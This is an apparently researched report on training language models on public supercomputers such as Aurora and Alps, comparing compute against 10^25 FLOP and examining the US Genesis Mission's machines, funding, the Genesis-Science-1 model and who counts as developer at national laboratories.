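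Intel's 2026 work on Aurora includes two complete runs. Vooturi and colleagues trained Mula-1B, an ordinary model, and Mula-7B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 4 trillion tokens each. They used 3,072 tiles, or 2.4% of the machine. With about 1 billion active parameters, the training compute is

6 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

or about 1/400 of 10^25. Both models actually have 1.3 billion active parameters, which raises the total to 3.1 × 10^22, or 1/320.

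The two runs used the same compute, but the mixture-of-experts model, Mula-7B-A1B, averaged 67.0% on nine benchmarks, while the ordinary model, Mula-1B, averaged 60.3%. Mula-1B scored no better than chance on MMLU, a four-choice test of broad academic knowledge. To check the new software, the team compared Mula-7B-A1B with OLMoE, a model of the same design from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained on 1.3 passes through the data instead of Mula's one. OLMoE averaged 68.5%, and the two models improved at a similar rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the Intel software trains a model correctly, which a throughput test can't show.

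Training of the 220-billion-parameter model in the same study stopped after 100 billion tokens. The model has 10 billion active parameters, so this took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train the much smaller Mula-7B-A1B.

### AuroraGPT

Argonne National Laboratory's own language-model project, AuroraGPT, began with the larger aim of building models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, according to *AuroraGPT*, the project page of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora. The page also describes the work as a pilot project to develop methods that scientists could use to build such models. When Aurora opened to researchers in January 2025, Rick Stevens, who leads AuroraGPT, called training language models for science "a big target" for the machine (insideHPC, *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*, 2025).

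The laboratory funded the work from its internal research budget. *AuroraGPT*, a September talk by Thakur (2025), described a plan to start at 7 billion parameters and move up to 70 billion and beyond. By December, Foreman had presented a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model whose training had stayed stable through 7 trillion tokens. Each took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/120 of 10^25. The first model used 64 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes, and the second used 256 in one run and 520 in another.

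Foreman calls the work "incredibly difficult in practice". The hardware and software were new, and the common training frameworks had little support for Intel's chips. Network and file-system problems grew with the number of nodes, and other users' jobs could disturb the file system. The original data-preparation program needed about an hour to index 2 trillion tokens, and the team rewrote it to run in two minutes.

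The AuroraGPT project was still going in 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's *About AuroraGPT* lists eight working groups, and Business Wire reported in May that researchers could query AuroraGPT through the laboratory's inference service, which runs models on Argonne's computers. None of these accounts mentions a finished AuroraGPT model with more than 7 billion parameters. The Swiss model Apertus is much larger, but its developers trained it on Alps, which has Nvidia chips.

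### The chips and the laboratories

Some of these difficulties come from the chips, and others from how a national laboratory works. A commercial project on AMD hardware helps to separate the two. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model that Zyphra developed with IBM and AMD. It has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 760 million are active, and was trained on about 14 trillion tokens. The team reports results comparable to Google's Gemma3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. AMD stands to gain from that result, but Zyphra released the model, so others can test it.

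Here is how ZAYA1 compares with the runs on national machines, with compute estimated from active parameters and tokens.

| Model | Machine | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Yin and colleagues | Frontier (AMD) | 6.7 billion | 15 billion | 6 × 10^20 | 1/17,000 |
| Largest FinGPT | LUMI (AMD) | 13.3 billion | 300 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1/420 |
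| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku (no GPUs) | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 | 1/340 |
| Mula-7B-A1B | Aurora (Intel) | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/320 |
| ZAYA1 | Zyphra's cluster (AMD) | 0.76 billion | 14 trillion | 6.5 × 10^22 | 1/150 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | Aurora (Intel) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1/120 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | Aurora (Intel) | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1/120 |

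ZAYA1 shows that by 2025 a company could use AMD's chips and software to train a competitive model of its size from start to finish. That makes it hard to blame AMD's chips or software in general for the small size of the laboratories' models. But ZAYA1 took slightly less compute than either AuroraGPT model, so it doesn't prove that AMD's chips can handle a frontier run.

Zyphra had newer hardware, though. Its MI300X chips have 192 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 64 for each half of a Frontier chip. For most of the training, each chip could therefore hold the whole model, and only data parallelism was needed. Teams using Frontier, LUMI and Aurora have to split models at much smaller sizes, and each split adds traffic between chips. Better software can only partly make up for this limit of the older chips.

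The cluster was also built specifically for model training. Each chip has its own network link at 50 gigabytes per second, and a separate network carries the training data and saved copies of the model, so storage traffic can't slow down communication between chips. Argonne's team, by contrast, shared its file system with Aurora's other users.

The larger difference between the laboratories' models and a 10^25 FLOP training run is machine time. At 35% utilization, all of Aurora could do the computation needed to train AuroraGPT-7B in just over two hours.

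## How large are the models trained on public machines so far?

Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, took about two-thirds of 10^25 FLOP to train, or about 80 times as much compute as AuroraGPT-7B. With its 2026 update, it appears to be the largest model pretrained to completion on a public machine. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs Alps. They released it in September 2025 with an 8-billion-parameter version.

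### The training total

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that they trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200 chips in Alps. The usual formula gives

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's own count is 6.74 × 10^24, because it includes operations that the formula leaves out.

The reported chip time is consistent with this total. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, in which the chips could have performed 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, so utilization was about 32%, close to the 35% assumed for the machines compared earlier. But the 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime and the slow early period. The team estimates that repeating the run with those overheads included would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That would lower utilization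 to 21%, and at that rate a run of 10^25 FLOP on all of Alps would take about 51 days instead of 31.

CSCS (2026) announced an update, Apertus 1.5, in July. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers continued pretraining the original models on text, images and audio, using 2 trillion more tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller. If each new token took as much compute as the old ones, the larger model's training has now used about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Another 5.3 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25. CSCS plans regular updates, so this could happen without anyone starting a new model.

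| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% | 7.6% |
| Apertus 70B | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Alps | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 10^23 | 1% | 0.1% |
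| AuroraGPT-7B | Aurora | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The ranking would differ by parameter count. The 220-billion-parameter model that Vooturi and colleagues partly trained on Aurora has three times as many parameters as Apertus but used less than a thousandth of the compute. China's state centers may have completed larger runs without publishing them, and projects such as Europe's OpenEuroLLM, Japan's LLM-jp and the US Genesis Mission's Genesis-Science-1 could change the ranking.

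Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released two months earlier, took roughly 75 times as much compute to train. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that Apertus has been downloaded four million times but is weak on key tasks, which limits its competitiveness.

### What went wrong on Alps

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the project from the engineers' perspective. Preparation began in 2024, and the main pretraining lasted from March to early August 2025, starting with the 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the parts of Alps already worked well separately, but problems arose when all of them were used together for months.

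Storage was an early problem. The training text filled 63 terabytes on hard disks shared with the center's other users. Thousands of processes read the text at the same time, and unrelated jobs slowed them down, so the training speed varied from one run to the next. The engineers moved the text to solid-state drives and kept the hard disks for checkpoints, the saved copies of the model from which a run can restart. Some of the problems came back with the 8-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model processes more text per second.

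The interconnect slowed down as the team added nodes. The engineers and their industry partners traced this to short control messages that got stuck behind bulk data on a congested network. They changed the software to send the control messages separately. They also found that mismatched versions of two communication libraries made the exchange of results unstable. Combining many small exchanges into fewer large ones also helped, because each exchange has a fixed delay.

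A Linux bug also caused crashes. A fix had existed since 2022, but the newest version of Linux that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained the bug. Another fault came from the design of the GH200, which lets the main processor and the GPU share memory. Linux filled the GPU's memory with cached files and did not reliably clear them, so training jobs ran out of memory. The engineers began clearing the files before each job and rejecting any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory free. A defect in an Nvidia software library crashed small jobs occasionally and large jobs almost every time.

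After these repairs, each chip processed 723 tokens per second in a job of 4,096 chips, about 80% of the efficiency that the team measured on 32 chips. The project also faced delays when a storm interrupted the lake-water cooling and when the center had to make room for teams competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing research.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tried faster 8-bit arithmetic on the smaller Apertus model. They switched to it after about 8 trillion tokens, and training sped up by 26%. But after another 300 billion tokens the model's prediction error rose, and they went back to 16 bits. They later got stable 8-bit training with a modified model design, so future projects may be able to use the faster arithmetic.

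### Lucie 7B on Jean Zay

The French model Lucie 7B is more typical of what public centers have supported. The OpenLLM-France consortium developed it on the newest part of Jean Zay, which has 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours over three months, an average of about 260 chips at a time.

Training Lucie took about 5% of a year's capacity on its part of Jean Zay, and the main Apertus run took about 6% of a year's capacity on Alps. The shares are similar, but Alps has more than seven times as many chips as that part of Jean Zay, and the Apertus team used them far more efficiently. The main Apertus run took about ten times as many GPU-hours as Lucie and 70 times as much arithmetic.

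The GPU-hours for Apertus and Lucie may not be fully comparable, since the Apertus figure leaves out failures and Lucie's may include them. But EPFL's *Apertus* gives a combined budget of over 10 million GPU-hours for Apertus and several other models, and even 10 million is only 17 times Lucie's total. At 32% utilization, Lucie's hours would have been enough to train the same model on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion, so a larger training run did not necessarily require a larger allocation.

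### Sharing a full machine

Public machines have little spare time. Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, said in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that Alps had been fully booked from the start. Demand for a new supercomputer normally builds over several years, but AI, and Apertus in particular, filled Alps almost immediately. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* puts average use of Jean Zay's H100 chips at about 88%.

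Some teams get computing time from several centers. *It's All Training* (2026), a study of training language models on synthetic text, thanks EuroHPC for time on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona and the French agency GENCI for time at the center that runs Jean Zay. Separate grants can support more experiments, but they are hard to combine into one large run, because the chips have to exchange results at every step.

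Even a team with enough computing hours has to fit its run into the center's queue. CSCS set up a separate queue for large jobs, raised the job time limit to 48 hours and kept spare nodes ready to replace broken ones. At that limit, a 90-day run needs at least 45 consecutive jobs. Each Apertus job queued the next one once it had started properly, and saved a checkpoint a few minutes before its time ran out. Hardware failed every few hours, so the team also saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed.

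Jobs on the same machine also slow each other down because they share the network. To measure this, Raffi and colleagues reserved between 1,320 and 2,720 chips on each of four machines and ran mixtures of their imitation training jobs. They also ran jobs through the normal queue, alongside other users' real traffic.

| Machine | Largest models tested | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 15% slowdown on average for a 70-billion-parameter model on 224 chips, or 5% with nodes grouped by switch | Up to 23.6 times slower on 8 chips |
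| Leonardo | 65% slowdown on average for a mixture-of-experts model on about 1,000 chips in the normal queue | Up to 106 times slower on 8 chips |
| Alps | Little effect, apart from a few slowdowns of 10% or more for a mixture-of-experts model on 512 chips in the normal queue | Slowdowns of up to 60% in eight runs of a 7-billion-parameter model |
| LUMI | No significant slowdown | Results too variable to interpret for simple data parallelism |

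The extreme figures are a poor guide to frontier training because they come from a small image model trained with simple data parallelism. Its steps are so short that one delayed message can take longer than the calculation. The Leonardo result is more relevant. The scheduler had spread those jobs over more than ten sections of the network, and Raffi and colleagues saw no such slowdown when jobs stayed within three. Leonardo's network also has half the bandwidth of JUPITER's.

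Reserved nodes usually gave steadier speeds than the normal queue, except with pipeline parallelism on JUPITER. All the jobs were smaller than the 4,096-chip Apertus run and lasted only minutes. Still, for most large models the loss of speed was around 15% or less. That matters over a run of several months, but it can't explain why most public models were trained with a hundred times less compute than 10^25 FLOP.

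### Text, staff and work after pretraining

A shortage of text probably wasn't what kept Apertus below 10^25 FLOP. The team removed text from websites that block AI crawlers, including copies collected as far back as 2013. This cut their main English dataset from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens and the multilingual one from 47 trillion to 45 trillion. Training the 70-billion-parameter model to 10^25 FLOP would have required about 22 trillion tokens.

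Reaching 10^26 operations would take a model of about 370 billion parameters, even with 45 trillion training tokens. Much of that multilingual text may also be less useful for training than the part the team chose, and a public project that respects opt-outs can't replace it with whatever text a company might collect.

To check those opt-outs, researchers used the CSCS network to fetch current crawler rules from a very large number of websites, and internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If the providers had blocked the center's addresses, scientists with no connection to Apertus would have lost access to outside services.

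The shortage of experienced people is harder to measure. The Apertus contributor list names 16 people under infrastructure and 12 under pretraining, and some of the infrastructure staff also look after a machine used by weather forecasters, chemists and astrophysicists. Specialists from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps, helped find several of the faults. Coles and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose academic machine can train a model of this size, but only with substantial and sustained engineering work.

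That work continues after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so the machine has to run several copies of the model while also training it. The software for this worked well in small experiments, but few people had used it on large supercomputers, and problems appeared on thousands of chips. One program, VeRL, assigned network ports at random, and two processes on a node sometimes received the same port. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% at small scale but 78% on 256 nodes. By default, VeRL made every GPU load its own copy of the 150-gigabyte model, which overwhelmed the storage system until the engineers loaded the model once and distributed it over the network. Rebuilding the software after a change could take 8 to 10 hours.

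### Changes a center could make now

Part of Alps would have been enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. At the pace of the team's 90-day estimate, the run would have taken about 134 days on the same 4,096 chips and used 13 million GPU-hours, roughly 14% of the machine's annual capacity. The main obstacle is awarding that much time to one project, which would mean turning other scientists away.

A center can also change job limits, reserve spare nodes and keep a job's nodes close together without buying anything. CSCS did some of this during the Apertus project. It can move nodes between groups of users by changing the nodes' software labels, and it temporarily gave Apertus more chips to meet the release deadline. When other urgent work took most of the machine, the same system guaranteed Apertus a minimum share.

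Even with all of Alps reserved, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 17 months at 21% utilization, and the Apertus team never tested its software on more than 4,096 chips. JUPITER would need almost eight months at the same utilization. Shortening these times substantially requires new hardware, which takes years to fund and install, or higher utilization, which depends on engineers and software rather than scheduling. CSCS is building tools that check nodes before a job starts and help staff find the cause of a slowdown. It is still evaluating how well Alps handles mixture-of-experts models.

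## What is the Genesis Mission building, and who will train on it?

The US national laboratories are getting new AI hardware through the Genesis Mission, a program that President Trump began on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363. It is meant to join the Energy Department's computers, data and 17 laboratories into one AI platform for science. Seven new supercomputers are part of the program or arriving alongside it. For at least one of them, a company shares the cost and half of the machine's time is for sale.

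### What the order requires

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The computing part combines the laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services and must support large-scale model training as well as simulation. The data part gives researchers access to federal, open and proprietary datasets, plus synthetic data that the department's machines generate. The model part consists of AI agents and "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models that each cover one scientific field and that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The platform also includes robotic laboratories where AI directs the experiments.

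The order doesn't call for a general-purpose language model or set a size for any model. It doesn't provide money either, and several of its instructions apply only as far as existing appropriations allow.

| Deadline | What the Secretary of Energy must do |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| February 22, 2026 (90 days) | Identify the federal and industry computers available |
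| March 24, 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more datasets |
| July 22, 2026 (240 days) | Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments |
| August 21, 2026 (270 days) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 (one year) | Send the President the first annual report |

The department has since announced 26 challenges, including fusion energy, the power grid and the design of new materials.

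Outside partners can join through cooperative research agreements, user agreements or other contracts. The department has to write standard terms for sharing data and models, and a policy on who owns the resulting inventions. It must also vet everyone who seeks access to the platform and hold partners to its cybersecurity, classification and export-control rules. The order does not reserve the machines for public research or stop a company from training its own model on them.

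### Seven machines

The Department of Energy is acquiring some of these machines through the competitive procurement it has long used, in which vendors bid to build a machine for a laboratory. It is acquiring others through partnerships, in which a company helps provide the machine. A department presentation describes Lux as a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business.

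| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Planned date | Latest known status | Who pays and owns | Companies' share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | 2026 | Running in November 2026 | AMD and the department co-invest; Oak Ridge leases | Half |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | 2028 | Vendors chosen | The department, through competitive procurement | None known |
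| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 2026 | In preparation in May 2026 | Partnership; owner unclear | Unclear |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No firm date | In preparation in May 2026 | Partnership; owner unclear | Unclear |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2027 and 2028 | First test server due in summer 2026 | The department's nuclear security agency | None known |
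| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2026 | Announced, with a smaller early-access system | The department | None known |

Discovery will succeed Frontier and, like Frontier, will be built by HPE. Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced Discovery and Lux on the same day in *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). AMD emphasizes that Discovery's chips will have full native 64-bit precision, so simulation will remain a large part of the machine's work.

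HPE is also building the Mission and Vision supercomputers. The NNSA (2026), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, presented the plans in July without giving a price. Doudna will succeed Perlmutter at Berkeley, though the department's timeline also extends Perlmutter's operation.

The terms for Argonne's machines matter most for AI training, because Solstice would be many times larger than any other machine in the table whose size the department has announced. In GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), Nvidia vice president Ian Buck says that Argonne will get the same hardware and software as the major AI companies, and that the machines will be there for "all of the scientists". He doesn't say whether Nvidia, Oracle or their customers will also get time on them.

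### How co-investment works on Lux

AMD and the Department of Energy are both putting money into Lux. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, told GovCIO Media that the laboratory leases the machine instead of buying it. Oak Ridge operates Lux and provides the space, power and cooling. The supplier normally keeps ownership under a lease, so Lux presumably belongs to AMD or one of its partners.

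In return, half of Lux's computing time is open to companies and public bodies that pay for access, and the other half goes to Genesis research. Oak Ridge National Laboratory puts the machine's total capacity at 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one hour on a group of eight chips. AMD uses some of the paid half for its own development and testing, and offers some to new partners. It is unclear how the department and AMD divide the customers' fees.

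A buyer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period, and a project can last up to five years. The buyer can spread the hours over the period or use them all in a few large jobs. Oak Ridge gives the example of using 3,200 chips for 18 days.

This is enough to train a large model. Oak Ridge rates each chip at 5 petaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit rate is about 2.5. At 35% utilization, one node-hour provides

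8 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The minimum purchase therefore provides about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the compute used to train the original Apertus 70B. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 400,000 node-hours, or 23% of the half of Lux's annual node-hours that is for sale, and would take 41 days on 3,200 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 4 million node-hours, more than Lux provides in a year.

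So a company could train a model past the lower of the two legal markers on a machine operated by a national laboratory, without entering a scientific competition for computing time. No such run has been announced. The Apertus team's experience on Alps suggests that the same run would be much harder to fit into an ordinary public allocation.

The partnership also brought Lux to Oak Ridge quickly. TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers* reports that Lux was originally due in early 2026, and that Lux and Discovery together cost more than $1 billion. In May, Tourassi expected Lux to be operational by July, and Oak Ridge later moved the date to October. Lux entered the TOP500 on November 16. Even with these delays, it arrived about 13 months after the announcement, while Discovery will take at least two years. This comparison somewhat overstates how much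 time the partnership saved, because Lux uses an existing chip and Discovery needs one that was still in development.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright prefers the faster method, which he described to an audience in May as making "a business deal that works for industry and government" without a long process. Under the Lux deal, public researchers give up half of the machine's time, which they would have had if the department had bought the same machine outright. The same public money, however, might have bought only a smaller machine.

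### Shared software and model tools

The American Science Cloud, led by Oak Ridge, is one of two programs that are supposed to make the separate machines work as one platform. It will connect computers, data and experimental facilities across the laboratories. Its design includes services to train, fine-tune and run models, a catalog of models and data, and a common system for access and allocations. Argonne's computing center is developing the service that runs models for users. A department-wide group is still working out the rules for cybersecurity and user vetting, so it is too early to say how easily a researcher at one laboratory will get a large training allocation at another.

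The other program is the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne received $30 million for it. ModCon's teams prepare scientific data, evaluate models and build shared tools for reasoning and for AI agents. One team works on AI self-improvement and another on safety and security. The department describes their output as reusable software for the teams working on its 26 challenges, and does not list one large model among the outputs.

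The American Science Cloud puts a common layer over existing centers, which keep their own machines. That should help a scientist who wants to use data from one laboratory and a model from another, but it does little for a frontier training run, which needs its chips at one site.

### The budget

The department awarded $320 million in December 2025, partly for these two programs, and offered another $293 million for research teams in March 2026. Phase I projects get $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test whether AI improves a particular kind of research. Phase II projects get $6 million to $15 million over three years.

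Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments at a July event, where the department also named its first 278 projects. If the $5 billion includes the two earlier sums, they make up about an eighth of it. The total is less than the $7 billion that Pilz and colleagues estimated for the hardware of xAI's Colossus alone, and the Genesis money has to cover much more than chips.

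The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's current name for AI.) The October awards included 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. One builds a digital copy of a fusion device to simulate and improve how it runs. Another expands a database of RNA structures fivefold so researchers can train models on it. These projects may produce useful scientific models, but their budgets are small for frontier training, even if the department provides the computing time separately.

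Companies have pledged more than the department has awarded to projects. In July, the department announced over $800 million in partner commitments. Microsoft committed $60 million of that, including $40 million in credit for its cloud and AI services over three years. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports $2.4 billion in pledges from 11 companies in October. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also took part. It is unclear whether the $2.4 billion includes the July pledges.

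These pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, not cash that the department can spend as it likes. A company that values its credits at list price can make a large pledge that costs it less than the stated amount. The credits also introduce scientists to products they may later have to pay for.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Critics say much of the federal money isn't new. On his supercomputing site, Glenn Lockwood argues that the department relabeled existing programs as Genesis work. His examples from the $320 million package include $79 million for SciDAC, an older scientific computing program, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion facility. He also believes the $293 million came out of other offices' research budgets, and that those offices then had to compete to get it back.

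*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, finds that most of the money for the December awards and the research teams comes from the Department of Energy's regular appropriations or the laboratories' internal research funds, and that some comes from the large tax and spending law Congress passed in 2025. The department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* credits that law and the department's other appropriations for the December awards.

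Budget cuts sharpen the dispute. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports significant cuts at the agencies leading the government's AI work.

Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science, runs the Genesis Mission. In an interview titled *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

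The critics have the better evidence on where the early money came from, but it is harder to tell whether other research suffered. A fusion group that gets its old budget back under the Genesis name may continue much the same work, while a group whose topic doesn't fit the 26 challenges may get nothing. Measuring the effect would require comparing each office's spending before and after the program began. The size of the announced awards isn't enough.

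### Genesis-Science-1

The program's most ambitious model is Genesis-Science-1, or GS1. The Energy Department and Arcee AI, a small San Francisco company, announced it on July 22, 2026. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" language model for long scientific tasks, such as repairing old simulation code or restarting a failed calculation. It will have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

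Arcee AI does most of the development of Genesis-Science-1 (GS1). According to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee will secure the computers, prepare the training data, train the model and release it. The laboratories will provide scientific material that has passed the department's release review, define realistic tasks and check the results. GS1 will not get general access to the department's systems, and people will have to approve its use of resources.

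Arcee says it has already secured the compute for GS1, but it doesn't name the supplier or say who pays. For its previous large model, Trinity Large, Arcee used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, with a private company, Prime Intellect, as its computing partner. It may have made a similar arrangement for GS1, in which case GS1 would not be trained on a public machine.

Money may also limit Arcee. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking is the rare powerful U.S.-made* describes a 30-person team that had raised just under $50 million and committed $20 million of it to Trinity in early 2026. Arcee may be able to raise more, since its website now carries a Fortune headline with a $1 billion valuation for the company. It has also invited infrastructure companies to contribute training capacity.

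A trillion parameters wouldn't necessarily make GS1 a large training run. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. Arcee AI trained it on 17 trillion tokens, so the compute was about

6 × 13 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or 13% of 10^25. A trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters would have about 33 billion of them. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half as much as the original Apertus 70B. To reach 10^25 FLOP, it would need about 51 trillion tokens. Arcee has not published GS1's active parameters or token count, and the next generation of Trinity, on which it will build GS1, may have a different design.

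The schedule was short. Contributors of pretraining data originally had until August 6 to apply, but the Department of Energy (2026) later listed a deadline of August 14 on its contributor portal, with the data due by August 28. Material for the later training stages was due on September 14. Arcee promised to release the weights and a technical report before the end of 2026, but there was no sign of a release by early December.

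Arcee lists the release of GS1 among its own tasks, while the department calls GS1 "its first open-weight model" and describes itself as releasing such models. The Department of Energy (2026) presents GS1 as the first of a family and is seeking more partners, data and models through its portal. In September, Arcee was still the only partner listed there.

### Company models at the laboratories

The program relies mainly on companies for general-purpose AI. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that another American company, Reflection AI, will provide open-weight models to the national laboratories. The October pledges give researchers access to AI tools from companies that also develop closed models. The laboratories themselves mostly train specialized scientific models, in line with the order's aims, and AuroraGPT is the closest they have come to a general language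 model of their own.

Open weights still give a laboratory some independence. It can keep one version of a model for years, run it on sensitive data without sending the data to a company, and train it further for a narrow field. None of this requires the computers or staff needed to pretrain the original model. For most scientific purposes, running and adapting open models is probably a better use of public machines than trying to match the largest companies.

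If built at its announced size, Solstice could change what the laboratories can do. At 35% utilization, half of the machine could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for almost 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The department has not announced a frontier training run for it. If Argonne adopts the terms Oak Ridge did for Lux, paying companies could get as much of that capacity as the scientists.

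## Who is the developer when a model is trained at a US national laboratory?

When a model is trained on a machine such as Solstice, four parties could count as its developer under AI law: the Department of Energy (DOE), the company or university that runs the laboratory, an outside partner, and a visiting research team. Argonne National Laboratory itself would not count, because it is a government site and not a legal person. Its staff work for a company, UChicago Argonne.

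### Government sites, outside operators

Sixteen of the department's 17 national laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The government owns or leases the land, buildings and machines, and a company or university employs the staff and runs the laboratory under a management and operating contract. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself (NLDC, 2021).

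Under a management and operating contract, the government sets a laboratory's objectives and a contractor handles the operations. NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, when the Army Corps of Engineers needed to attract scientists to build the atomic bomb. Congress then wrote it into law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

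| Laboratory | Contractor | Organizations behind it | Contract runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | University of Tennessee, Battelle Memorial Institute | March 2030 |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne | University of Chicago | September 2031 |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel National, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | September 2031 |
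| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Battelle Memorial Institute, University of California, Texas A&M University | October 2028 |
| Berkeley | Regents of the University of California | University of California | May 2030 |

The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the operators. That July list still showed the Argonne and Livermore contracts ending in September 2026, but DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* and the NNSA give the extended dates. All five are cost-plus contracts, in which the department pays the operator's costs plus a fee, so an operator that trains a model for the laboratory spends mostly public money.

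Berkeley has no separate operating company. Its contractor is the university's governing board, so a California state body runs a federal laboratory.

### What the contracts settle about AI

The department authorizes the work. A copy of a department filing on OMB.report lists the standard contract terms, which include a clause on work authorization and another on laws and department directives. A department order binds an operator once the contract includes it. For example, the department approved new orders on outside partnerships on August 5, 2026, and Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I* shows that they were added to that laboratory's contract on August 18.

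In practice, authority over AI is less clear. MeriTalk reports that the department's inspector general called in December 2025 for clearer lines of authority and for an AI governance framework that reflects how the laboratories develop and use AI.

*Rights in data-technology transfer* (2018), the standard data clause in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the government ownership of all technical data and computer software that the contractor first produces under the contract. The clause dates from 2000 and does not mention model weights, but it defines data as recorded information in any form and covers technical data in databases. The government therefore probably owns the weights of a laboratory-trained model, whether a court treats them as software or as data. If the laboratory fine-tunes a company's open model, the company still owns the original weights because the laboratory did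 not produce them.

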